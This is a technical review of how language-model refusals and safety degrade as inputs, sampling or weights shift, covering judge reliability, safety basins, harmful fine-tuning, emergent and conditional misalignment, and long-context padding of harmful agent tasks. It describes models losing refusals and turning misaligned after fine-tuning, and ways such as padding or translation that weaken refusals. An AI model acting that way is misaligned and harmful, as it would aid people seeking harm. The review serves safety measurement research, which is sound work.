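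Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likelier ones. In the simplest case, there are two possible opening tokens, one that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance. Temperature $T$ divides the log-odds between them by $T$. A logistic curve with steepness $k$ at temperature 1 then has steepness $k/T$ and a transition width of $4.39\,T/k$. For model A, with $k = 1$, the width is 4.39 at temperature 1, 2.2 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.1. The same model will therefore appear to fail more abruptly when tested at a temperature below 1 than at temperature 1, even though its weights haven't changed.

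Both settings are valid. If a product runs at low temperature, the sharper curve describes what its users will experience. But readers need to know how each study decoded its responses before they can compare transition widths between studies.

### When the judge can't tell

Moving a cut-off helps only if the judge's scores separate harmful responses from harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found four judges close to chance on responses that another judge had already flagged, and also tested whether better cut-offs would help. It measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. JailJudge, one of the judges, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, depending on the attack, which is too low for any cut-off to work well.

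Using several judges didn't solve the problem either. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but still contradicted the human readers. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges had scored most accurately, but some of that gain may be luck because the requests were chosen this way.

What unreliable judges do to a failure curve depends on whether their errors stay constant. If a judge flags a share $a$ of harmful responses and a share $b$ of harmless ones, and the true failure rate is $p$, the measured rate is

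$$b + (a - b)\,p.$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.4$, a true rise from 0% to 100% appears as a rise from 40% to 70%. The measured curve never crosses 10% or 90%, so its transition width is undefined.

Judge errors that change with the size of the shift are worse than constant ones, because they can create a jump in the measured failure rate when the true rate hasn't changed. Suppose a model's true failure rate stays at 10% and its judge catches 90% of harmful responses throughout. Beyond a certain shift, the model's prose becomes garbled, and the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags goes from 5% to 60%. The measured failure rate then rises from 14% to 63%, though the model is no more harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied with both the attack and the model, so it isn't safe to assume that errors stay constant.

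Small judging errors also compound over repeated attempts, which inflates the measured success rate of the Best-of-N jailbreak. Testers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts. If the model never produces anything harmful but the judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000, independently each time, the attack will be counted as successful in 10% of cases after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. A plot of success rate against number of attempts would then show near-total failure, even though every flag was a judging error. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

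### A smooth average of sudden changes

Averaging can instead hide abrupt failures. Suppose a model should refuse 100 harmful prompts. It always refuses each prompt at shifts smaller than that prompt's breaking point and always complies at larger ones. The breaking points are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 10. Each prompt's compliance curve has a transition width of zero, but the average compliance rate climbs in small, even steps from 10% at a shift size of 1 to 90% at 9, a width of 8.

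Safety degrades gradually when averaged over all of the developer's traffic. But a company that sends one type of request all day may find that the model's refusals vanish after a tiny change, and a developer who sees only this average will miss that.

A jump in the average is better evidence. No single prompt can add more than one percentage point to an average over 100 prompts, so a sudden rise of 90 points means the scores of at least 90 prompts jumped at the same place. Averaging therefore did not create the jump, although the scoring may have.

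Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's early warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average. When people learn to sort objects by a rule, for example, each may discover the rule suddenly but at a different time. The group average then rises gradually, because it mixes people who have discovered the rule with people who haven't.

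In conditioning, an animal learns that a signal predicts something such as food. According to Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) surveyed several kinds of conditioning experiment and found that individual animals' responses appeared more abruptly than theories of gradual learning would predict. They argued that the familiar smooth learning curve was an artefact of averaging over animals that had changed at different times.

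Harris agreed that only individual records could settle the matter, so he gave 23 rats 360 trials each. In each trial, a 30-second light or sound preceded a food pellet, and Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray. The group average rose smoothly. He then fitted a curve to each rat's record, using a formula that could describe either a step or a slow climb. A typical rat took 75 trials to go from 10% to 90% of its final response rate. Another started much later and took 109. Individual rats often started learning late, but they then learned fairly gradually. Although a smooth average can hide sudden changes in individuals, it isn't evidence that those changes occurred.

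Testers can repeat a trial on a language model with fixed weights, but not on a rat, because the rat learns from every trial. If the model answers the same prompt 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation, testers can estimate that prompt's failure rate with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. Repeating this at each shift size gives a separate curve for every prompt.

Averages over separately trained models can also mislead. The addition networks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* fell into clusters depending on their random seed. If half of a developer's fine-tuned copies always refused a request and the other half always complied, the average failure rate would be 50%, even though no copy would fail half the time.

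### Three curves from one test

These cases suggest that anyone who claims safety fails gradually or abruptly should report a continuous measure, a pass/fail measure and the curves for individual prompts, all from the same test.

The continuous measure is the hardest to supply. Testers can use the probability of a refusal, or a judge's raw scores if the judge is reliable. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, use a model's internal activity instead. They subtract an aligned model's average activity on 11 harmless prompts from its average on 11 harmful ones, and call the result a refusal direction. They then measure how closely a related model's activity on harmful prompts lines up with that direction, and convert the result to a score from 0 to 100. Across 18 variants of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests the models did not fulfil.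 However, one Llama variant scored much higher than its behaviour warranted.

Even this score can make a gradual failure look abrupt. Its last step passes the drop in alignment through a logistic function whose steepness the researchers set at 5, so the score changes steeply in the middle of its range even when alignment drops steadily. It is better to plot the drop itself. A correlation across finished models also doesn't show that the score would track one model's behaviour as a shift grows.

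Comparing the three curves can show whether scoring or averaging has created or hidden an abrupt failure. If the pass/fail rate jumps while the continuous measure changes gradually, the likely cause is the cut-off or the compounding of steps, and whether the jump matters depends on how the harm adds up. If the average is smooth but most individual prompts flip suddenly, under sampling as well as greedy decoding, users with narrow needs face abrupt failures that the average hides. If the continuous measure, the pass/fail rate and most individual prompts all jump at the same shift size, and human readers confirm the judge's verdicts on both sides of it, the model's own behaviour has very probably changed abruptly.

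## When the weights change: random perturbation and fine-tuning

Researchers can treat a model with seven billion weights as a point in a space of seven billion dimensions. Changing the weights moves the point, and the distance it moves is an obvious candidate for measuring the size of the shift. Inputs have no such natural scale, so failure curves are easier to draw for changes in weights. The best-known claim that safety fails abruptly comes from research on weight changes. According to this claim, an aligned model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weight space where its safety hardly varies, and safety drops sharply at the edge of that region.

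### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the idea. They picked a random direction in weight space, moved a model along it in small steps, and measured its safety at each one:

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat{d})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\hat{d}$ for the direction, $\alpha$ for how far the model has moved, and $S$ for the attack success rate. Some layers of a network have much larger weights than others, so a change of the same size could barely affect one layer and severely damage another. The researchers therefore scaled the random direction in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every layer has moved by 10% of the size of its weights.

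They did this with Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, using 20 steps per axis. At each step the model answered 80 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and a program counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. The attack success rate stayed about the same near the original weights and rose sharply further out, a change the paper compares to a step function. Llama-2's scores on multiple-choice questions about algebra, history and foreign policy changed more gradually, and its foreign policy score was slightly higher a short distance from the original weights than at them.

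The paper's sample answers from Llama-2 are more informative than the curves. The original model refused to write a tutorial on computer viruses and correctly solved a simple sum. At $\alpha = -0.25$ it still solved the sum, but it also began a fluent tutorial, which advised the reader to start by identifying the needs of the people they wanted to help. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it refused to write the tutorial but replied that the sum was unclear. At $-0.5$ and $0.5$ it wrote gibberish in reply to both. So the edge of the basin can be closer in one direction than in the opposite one, and a model can lose the ability to do arithmetic before it stops refusing harmful requests, or the other way round.

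Keyword scoring counts gibberish as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no refusal. Gibberish can't explain the whole wall, since Llama-2's text stayed fluent until $\alpha$ passed about 0.4 in either direction. But fluent text can also be of little use to an attacker, as with a virus tutorial that opens with the reader's wish to help people, so the height of the wall is a poor measure of severity. Keyword scoring also made the opposite mistake when the researchers gave the base version of Llama-2 the chat version's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The model sometimes just repeated the prompt, which the program counted as a refusal.

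Peng and colleagues found basins again with a language model as the judge and with a second set of harmful requests. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion one. The steepness of the walls is less certain. If the 20 steps run from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, neighbouring points are 0.05 apart, and a failure rate that climbed steadily between two of them would still look like a jump. The experiment therefore gives only an upper limit on the width of the transition.

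The flat floor also exists only for plain requests. The team tested six jailbreak prompts that other researchers had built against Llama-2, and four worked on the original weights. Fewer worked when the weights were slightly different. An optimised jailbreak may depend on the exact weights it was built against, although six prompts is a very small sample.

### What VISAGE measures

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. It averages the safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate in per cent) over random points with $\alpha$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$:

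$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[100 - S(\alpha)\right], \qquad S(\alpha) < 100$$

The four original models looked about equally safe, with attack success rates between 0.2% and 2.5% on 520 requests, but their VISAGE scores differed. Llama-3 scored highest, followed by Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2 and Vicuna on the same small sets of harmful examples. With ten examples, the attack success rate rose to 85% for Llama-2 and 89% for Vicuna. Llama-2's VISAGE score was 85.3, while Vicuna's was 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another. The researchers conclude that VISAGE predicts how well safety will survive fine-tuning. With two models, though, even a random score would have a 50% chance of getting the order right, and both models had lost nearly all their safety.

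VISAGE is also unsuited to distinguishing abrupt failure from gradual failure. The condition on the right of the formula excludes every point where all attacks succeed, so a basin with a perfectly safe floor and vertical walls would score 100 whether it was wide or narrow. The researchers describe the score as an average depth and suggest separate measures of width and smoothness for future work.

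### Do abilities have basins too?

According to Peng and colleagues, the basin shape is peculiar to safety, but Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety. They added random noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, had the models write out answers to the tests, and marked each answer as a pass or a fail.

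Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They say the earlier team scored abilities by likelihood, the probability a model gives to the right answer, which changes smoothly as the weights change, but scored safety as pass or fail based on generated text. When Chen and colleagues used a likelihood score, the landscape was smooth and the basin disappeared. The original contrast between a sudden loss of safety and a gradual loss of abilities may therefore mostly reflect the different scoring methods.

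Even under pass/fail scoring, the score doesn't drop all at once at the edge of a basin. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was 0.88 with no noise, 0.80 with noise of size 0.003 on each weight, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. By linear interpolation, the score fell from nine-tenths of its starting value to one-tenth between about 0.0031 and 0.0058. That range is nearly as wide as the range from zero to 0.0031, over which the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score. Basins also depend on the size of the model. A Qwen model with half a billion weights had a smooth landscape without a clear basin, while the basin of the 32-billion version was nearly twice the size of the 7-billion one.

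Chen and colleagues argue that pass/fail scoring does not explain the whole basin. They report that inside the basin the model often changed its wording while its final answer stayed correct, even though it always picked the most probable token. This rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that small changes to the weights never alter which token is most probable and so leave the output unchanged.

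A subtler version of the sceptical account is still possible. Pass/fail scoring of the final answer treats many different wordings as equal, so the model could be losing confidence all the way across the basin floor while its score stays the same. The researchers allow that confidence may change inside the basin. To settle the question for safety, someone would have to plot both the probability of refusal and the attack success rate along the same random direction.

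### Direction matters more than distance

Fine-tuning doesn't move a model's weights in a random direction, so a basin mapped with random noise may be a poor guide to what happens when a company adapts a model. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of direction, all scaled to the same length.

They searched for the worst direction, meaning the change of a given size that did the most damage. In every model, all the scores had collapsed by the smallest distance they plotted. The two results are compatible because, in a space of billions of dimensions, nearly all directions can be harmless while a few are disastrous.

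The directions of real fine-tuning fell in between. Qwen's developers had trained Qwen2.5-7B further on data similar to its original training data, and along that direction the landscape looked much as it did along random ones. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower and sharper basin. Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers soon taught the model to open its replies with agreement. Safety collapsed rapidly along this direction, while general knowledge, mathematics and coding remained intact.

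The same paper lists how far some of these runs moved the weights. For comparison, noise of size 0.003 on each of seven billion weights moves them a total distance of $0.003 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 251$, which the researchers use as the radius of the basin.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| Further training by Qwen's developers | 152 |
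| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful examples | 0.071 |

The run on harmful data moved the weights less than a two-thousandth as far as the developers' own further training, partly because it was very short. Judged by distance alone, it would be the safest change in the table, yet training on harmful data was what destroyed safety in these experiments. Plain distance in weight space, like the share of weights changed, is therefore a poor axis for a failure curve on its own.

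A popular explanation is that safety stays intact as long as fine-tuning keeps the model inside the basin. Peng and colleagues drew this conclusion after saving their model after each of five passes through 100 harmful examples and finding that every pass took it further from the original until it left the basin. The explanation is true by definition if "the basin" means the region where the model is safe, but the table gives a reason to doubt it if the term means the region that researchers have mapped with random noise.

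Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, tried to describe the dangerous directions in weight space. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version and called the difference the alignment direction. Llama-2-7B stayed safe when they moved its weights far along this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they moved them along directions obtained by harmful fine-tuning. They describe the safe region as a narrow corridor. They also found that harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction.

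Being at right angles to the alignment direction can't be enough to make a change harmful. In a space of billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one, including the random directions along which other researchers found a broad floor. Still, penalizing movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, averaged over five mixtures of harmless and harmful data, with no loss of accuracy on the task the model was learning.

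### Flattening the walls

Plaut's case for caution, in the first section, relied on a limit to how fast things can get worse with distance. Chen and colleagues show how to impose such a limit on a model whose walls are steep. The developer adds fresh random noise of size $\sigma$ to the weights whenever the model runs, and considers its average safety over all possible noise. Because of the averaging, no single direction can hide a cliff. If the noisy model is safe with probability $p$ before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance $D$, then afterwards it is safe with probability at least

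$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds in every direction, including the worst.

The guarantee covers only very small changes to the weights. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, the guaranteed probability is 61% at a distance of 0.003 and 2% at 0.01. Even the gentler of the two Alpaca runs moved the weights 25 times further than that, and the researchers acknowledge that common fine-tuning runs all lie outside the guaranteed region. The paper is inconsistent about how much noise Qwen tolerates, giving the level as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. If 0.03 is correct, the guarantee reaches ten times as far.

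Developers might instead train models to tolerate more noise. The same researchers trained a small GPT-2 model, with 127 million weights, while adding noise to its weights at every step. Under the strongest noise they tested, its error in predicting text rose from 3.11 to 3.52, while the error of an ordinarily trained copy rose from 3.05 to 7.41. The noise-trained model also forgot less during later fine-tuning. This is close to what engineers call graceful degradation, since the model starts out slightly worse but declines far more slowly. But the experiment measured text prediction, so nobody knows yet whether refusals in a large model would respond the same way.

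### How safety declines during fine-tuning

Developers and customers who fine-tune a model choose the data rather than a direction in weight space, so a natural measure of the shift is the amount of harmful material in that data. The evidence is mixed on whether safety behaviour fails abruptly as this amount increases.

In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the attack success rate against Llama-2 rose from 0.2% to 85% after training on ten harmful examples, then to 90% with 50 and 95% with 100. Nearly all of the rise occurred within the first ten examples, and tests with fewer than ten would be needed to tell whether it was a sudden jump or a steep but gradual increase.

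Yang and colleagues instead mixed harmful examples into a larger number from a harmless task. They fine-tuned the same Llama-2 chat model on mixed sets of 1,000 examples, varying the harmful share. They then used a separate model to count how many of the fine-tuned model's answers to new malicious requests were unsafe.

| Harmful share of the data | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe answers, with the penalty |
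|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 6.0% |

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the failure rate climbs unevenly and is still below 50% at the last point measured. The number of harmful examples seems to matter less than their share of the data. When the researchers held that share at 10% and enlarged the data set from 500 to 2,500 examples, the number of harmful examples grew from 50 to 250, but the rate of unsafe answers stayed between 12% and 18% with no clear trend.

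Ten harmful examples alone did far more damage than 250 mixed with harmless ones. The two studies also differed in method. The first updated all of the model's weights and counted refusal phrases, while the second trained a small set of added weights and used a model as the judge. But Peng and colleagues also found that the other training examples mattered within their own set-up. When they mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 examples of safe behaviour, the attack success rate of both models ended at 1.3% or less.

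Harmless data can also erode safety, though usually by less. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary, harmless instructions. They chose the examples by gradient, which measures how strongly each example would change the weights. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.8% with moderate-gradient examples, 12.7% with randomly selected ones and 18.4% with the highest-gradient ones. The results for Llama-3.1-8B followed the same order.

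The examples with the highest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as sorting items into categories, with answers averaging about 12 tokens. The models had learned to write at length, so training them to be terse produced large gradients. After this training, their output probabilities were closer to those of the unaligned base model, which suggests that it had undone some of their alignment as well as their wordiness.

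In their background section, Bach and colleagues repeat the earlier finding that safety collapses like a step function at the edge of the basin, and they warn that a single large update could push a model past that edge. Their own attack success rates of 6%, 13% and 18% fit that picture poorly because they fall between safety and collapse, though these averages may hide sudden flips on individual requests.

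They also tested gradient clipping, a direct remedy for large updates that caps the size of each one without changing which examples are used. In a longer experiment, Qwen learned four tasks in succession, and its attack success rate averaged 36.7% across the stages. Clipping lowered this only to 31.2%, while selecting examples with mid-sized gradients lowered it to 10.2%. Clipping should have helped much more if oversized updates were the main problem, so many small updates in the wrong direction can evidently do the same damage. The rates varied widely between stages, so a sudden loss of safety at one stage may not show up in these averages.

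### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* found that refusals are worded much alike whatever the request, and also tested whether this makes them fragile. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B learned to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe reply tailored to the request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing each almost perfectly after about 100 training steps. The gradients were also similar in size, at 59 for the refusal and 54 for an arbitrary string, compared with 7 for the tailored reply. It seems that a model can learn to refuse by memorising the wording, without connecting the refusal to what is wrong with the request.

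Researchers then trained several models on 10,000 harmless instructions to see how much of their safety remained. Mistral-7B with fixed refusals gave harmful answers to 24% of test requests before this training and 87% afterwards. With tailored replies, the figures were 11% and 70%. Tailored replies reduced the loss but didn't come close to preventing it. The study reports safety only before and after the extra training, so it can't show whether the loss was abrupt.

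It does show that a low failure rate before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. In a second experiment, the models learned safety from preferences between pairs of answers. A Mistral model trained this way gave harmful answers to 0.06% of requests, and a Vicuna model to 7.6%. After the same harmless fine-tuning, the rates rose to 75% for Mistral and 49% for Vicuna, so a customer who chose by the first test would have picked the model that ended up less safe.

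### Emergent misalignment

The direction of fine-tuning may also help explain emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training data to unrelated questions. In the original demonstration, a model trained on insecure code became misaligned, but a second model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not.

Chen and colleagues explain this with basins, regions of weight space within which an ability stays intact. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in the direction that training on insecure code would push them, and separately in the direction for secure code. General knowledge survived to about the same distance in both directions, but refusals of harmful requests broke down at a much shorter distance in the insecure direction. On this account, the model leaves the safety basin while still inside the knowledge basin, so it becomes misaligned but stays capable.

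However, this explanation may not account for emergent misalignment, because it concerns harmful requests that a model should refuse, while emergent misalignment shows up in malicious answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard test of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. A shorter distance to the loss of refusals may accompany emergent misalignment without causing it.

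Rao and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment sets in suddenly. They describe an earlier study by Turner and colleagues as having found a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned states, with a matching signature inside the model. For their test, they froze the weights of Qwen2.5-14B and trained only a small add-on, in its simplest form a single direction in weight space. They then measured how sharply the add-on's path turned at each step, using its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The measure is $-1$ when the path is straight and $+1$ when it doubles back on itself.

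During the first round of fine-tuning on bad financial advice, the path of the weights turned sharply at around step 200. There was no such turn in the next two rounds, first of good advice and then of bad again, even though the model's behaviour changed drastically at the start of the good round. The researchers conclude that the internal signatures reported earlier don't consistently accompany misaligned behaviour. A developer who relied on sharp turns in the weights to detect changes in behaviour could therefore miss a change or raise a false alarm.

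The behavioural curves are too coarse to settle the matter. Each point is based on eight questions, with 50 answers to each. If the model's answers to one question flip from always aligned to always misaligned, the overall misalignment rate rises by 12.5 percentage points. A few such flips could look like a phase transition of the whole model.

### Repairs, relapses and conditional misalignment

The same experiment offers the most direct evidence on hysteresis, but the effect of answer length already described explains the lasting protection that realignment seemed to give. Before matching the lengths, the researchers also ran the rounds in the opposite order and found that a first round of good advice did not stop a later round of bad advice from misaligning the model.

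There is better evidence that fine-tuning can leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged while making its safety less robust to further changes in its weights. The Qwen model that Bach and colleagues tested still resisted 94% of attacks after fine-tuning on examples with moderate gradients, compared with 98% before. But its VISAGE score, which measures this robustness, fell from 78.5 to 65.5. In the nuclear engineers' terms, this is a latent weakness. The attack success rate therefore understates the risk to a customer who fine-tunes the model again.

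The usual tests can also miss an incomplete repair. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad financial advice, repairs it with sound advice about health, and then tests it with general questions. The model might answer all of them well and still give harmful answers whenever a conversation resembles the bad financial examples. This would be conditional misalignment, where the misbehaviour persists only in contexts similar to the data that caused it. Rao and colleagues found that the success of realignment depended strongly on the subject matter of the data, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

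Ordinary safety training also depends on context. When Peng and colleagues removed the default system prompt from an early version of Mistral-7B, its VISAGE score fell from 74 to 21, although its weights had not changed. Without its usual prompt, Vicuna was less safe at its original weights than at some slightly altered ones. The researchers suspect that its training had rarely included conversations without a system prompt. To check a repaired model for conditional misalignment, testers would therefore need to reproduce the topic, format and style of the harmful training data. A customer may not know what those data were.

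## When the inputs change: longer contexts and other languages

Inputs can become less like the training data even when nobody is attacking the model and its weights stay the same. Conversations grow longer, people paste in whole reports, and many users write in languages that made up only a tiny share of the training text.

### Padding an agent's instructions

AgentHarm is a public test that gives an agent harmful instructions, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it as real, and simulated tools for carrying them out. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the test's 44 tasks with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of text. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions that every model could follow without padding, so that length would be the main thing that varied.

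The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. It came before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, like material a user adds to an instruction. The main results come from random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
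| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's maximum length | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

The paper gives two conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens. Refusals fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but to half their starting level, which would be about 40%, according to the results section. The failure rate at that length is therefore either about 90% or about 60%. All four models now have successors, so the shapes of the curves matter more than the exact numbers.

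### Refusing less and doing less

Fewer refusals need not mean more harm. An agent completes a harmful task only if it doesn't refuse and is also able to finish. If $r$ is its refusal rate and $c$ its average score on the tasks it attempts, its score on harmful tasks is roughly

$$(1 - r)\,c.$$

Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although it was refusing less. At 200,000 tokens it could no longer do even the harmless tasks, so $c$ was close to zero. On this test, the loss of ability cancelled out the drop in refusals.

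That protection lasts only as long as the agent stays incompetent. If a developer improved the model's handling of long inputs until $c$ was back at 90% but didn't change its refusals, the score on harmful tasks would be 18% with $r$ at 80%, 54% with $r$ at 40%, and 81% with $r$ at 10%.

For GPT-4.1-nano, both factors lowered the score. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, and its performance on harmless tasks halved. Multiplying the two changes gives about 32% of the starting score, so together they can account for nearly all of the threefold decrease that Hadeliya and colleagues report. The rise in refusals alone would have lowered the score by only a little over a third.

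Some of the refusals may be a symptom of lost ability. An agent that has lost track of its instructions after 200,000 random tokens may reply that it can't help, and a judge will probably count this as a refusal. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, and they question whether the refusal rate is a useful safety measure when testers can't identify the trigger.

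The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that searches for someone's home address and then declines to publish it has already gathered the information. A small percentage of the refusals came only after the agent had used at least one tool, and their share grew in longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

### Curves that rise, fall or turn back

If failing means not refusing a harmful task, none of these four failure curves has a transition width, because none runs from a 10% failure rate to 90%. GPT-4.1-nano's failure rate starts at about 95% and falls as the context grows, at least up to 200,000 tokens. At 800,000 tokens its failure rate is higher again, and its performance is worse still. Grok 4 Fast's failure rate starts at about 20% and climbs, DeepSeek-V3.1's rises a little and then drops, and GPT-5's stays low.

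The distinction between gradual and abrupt failure assumes that safety is good near the training distribution and gets worse further out. This is false for a model that refuses almost nothing at ordinary lengths, and it also fails if length has two opposing effects. As padding grows, an agent may become worse at noticing that a task is harmful, which lowers refusals, and more likely to give up on a confusing input, which raises them. If these effects begin at different lengths, the refusal rate will change direction as the context gets longer.

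Testing only the ends of an axis can miss the worst behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about the same on harmful tasks with no padding as it did near its maximum length, but it scored higher, and so did more harm, in between, at up to 50,000 tokens. The difference was small and, with only 44 tasks, could be chance, but a larger one could be missed in the same way.

Averages over all the tasks also hide differences between kinds of harm. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused none of the disinformation or copyright tasks at any length. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to rise at shorter lengths for financial fraud than for most other kinds of harm.

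The type of padding also limits how far these curves apply to real use, since hardly anyone follows an instruction with 200,000 random tokens. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, perhaps because the instructions were closer to where the agent had to act on them. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and worst when it was a list of other tasks.

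### Length, dilution and implied requests

Padding makes an input longer, but it also makes the harmful request a smaller part of it. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these effects for safety classifiers, models that flag harmful text for other systems. Its main test places an unsafe passage in neutral text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. A control fills the same length with copies of the unsafe passage. A classifier that misses the single passage but flags the repeated one has trouble with dilution rather than length. Hadeliya and colleagues had no such control, so dilution could explain some of their results.

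Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, each with no surrounding text, with 16,000 tokens of it and with 64,000 tokens. When the context stated the request openly, the average share of safe responses fell from 100% to 96% and then 95%. When the harmful purpose was only implied, it fell from 55% to 43% and then 42%. Most of the drop in both cases came within the first 16,000 tokens. Even the full drop was smaller than the 45-point gap between open and implied requests with no surrounding text.

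The average of 95% conceals one bad case. Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to every open request with no added text, but only to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. For implied requests, the models differed even in the direction of the change:

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
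| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% |

These figures are shares of safe responses, averaged over three versions of each request. The two GPT-5 models got worse and then partly recovered, while Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash became safer as the context grew. Three points are too few to show the shape of a curve. A response also counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five scores, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may have seemed safer at 64,000 tokens because its harmful answers became less complete.

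In the cases the researchers checked, loss of ability doesn't explain the declines. GPT-oss-20b pieced together the purpose of similar harmless requests at least 95% of the time at every context length, but its safe responses to the implied harmful ones fell from 89% to 48%. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. In Grok 4 Fast's collapse, by contrast, ability disappeared faster than refusals did. A single model could show both patterns at different lengths. If so, medium-length contexts would be the most dangerous, because they would be long enough to weaken refusals but short enough for the model to remain competent.

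More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect of context length but did not remove it. At the low reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 72% of implied requests with no added text, but only 12% at 64,000 tokens. At the high setting, the rate fell from 92% to 63%. Developers have since replaced even the newest models in this study, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Long inputs take a lot of compute to process, so some systems compress them into a shorter internal form before the model reads them, which creates a distribution shift of its own. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that compression substantially weakened refusals of harmful prompts, on two standard collections and the paper's own, while refusals of safe prompts stayed close to zero.

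### What a raw success rate mixes together

Safety tests are mostly in English, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this is especially true of tests for the gravest risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Earlier studies found that translating a harmful request into a "low-resource" language, one with little text available for training, often bypassed a model's refusals. The natural explanation is that safety training in English doesn't carry over to languages the model handles less well.

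A raw success rate can't show whether safety training works less well in another language. Suppose a model fulfils 5% of harmful requests in English and 12% in Swahili. Its safety training may work less well in Swahili, or Swahili may be harder for every model. A few requests may also have lost their alarming wording in translation, or the translator may have made mistakes.

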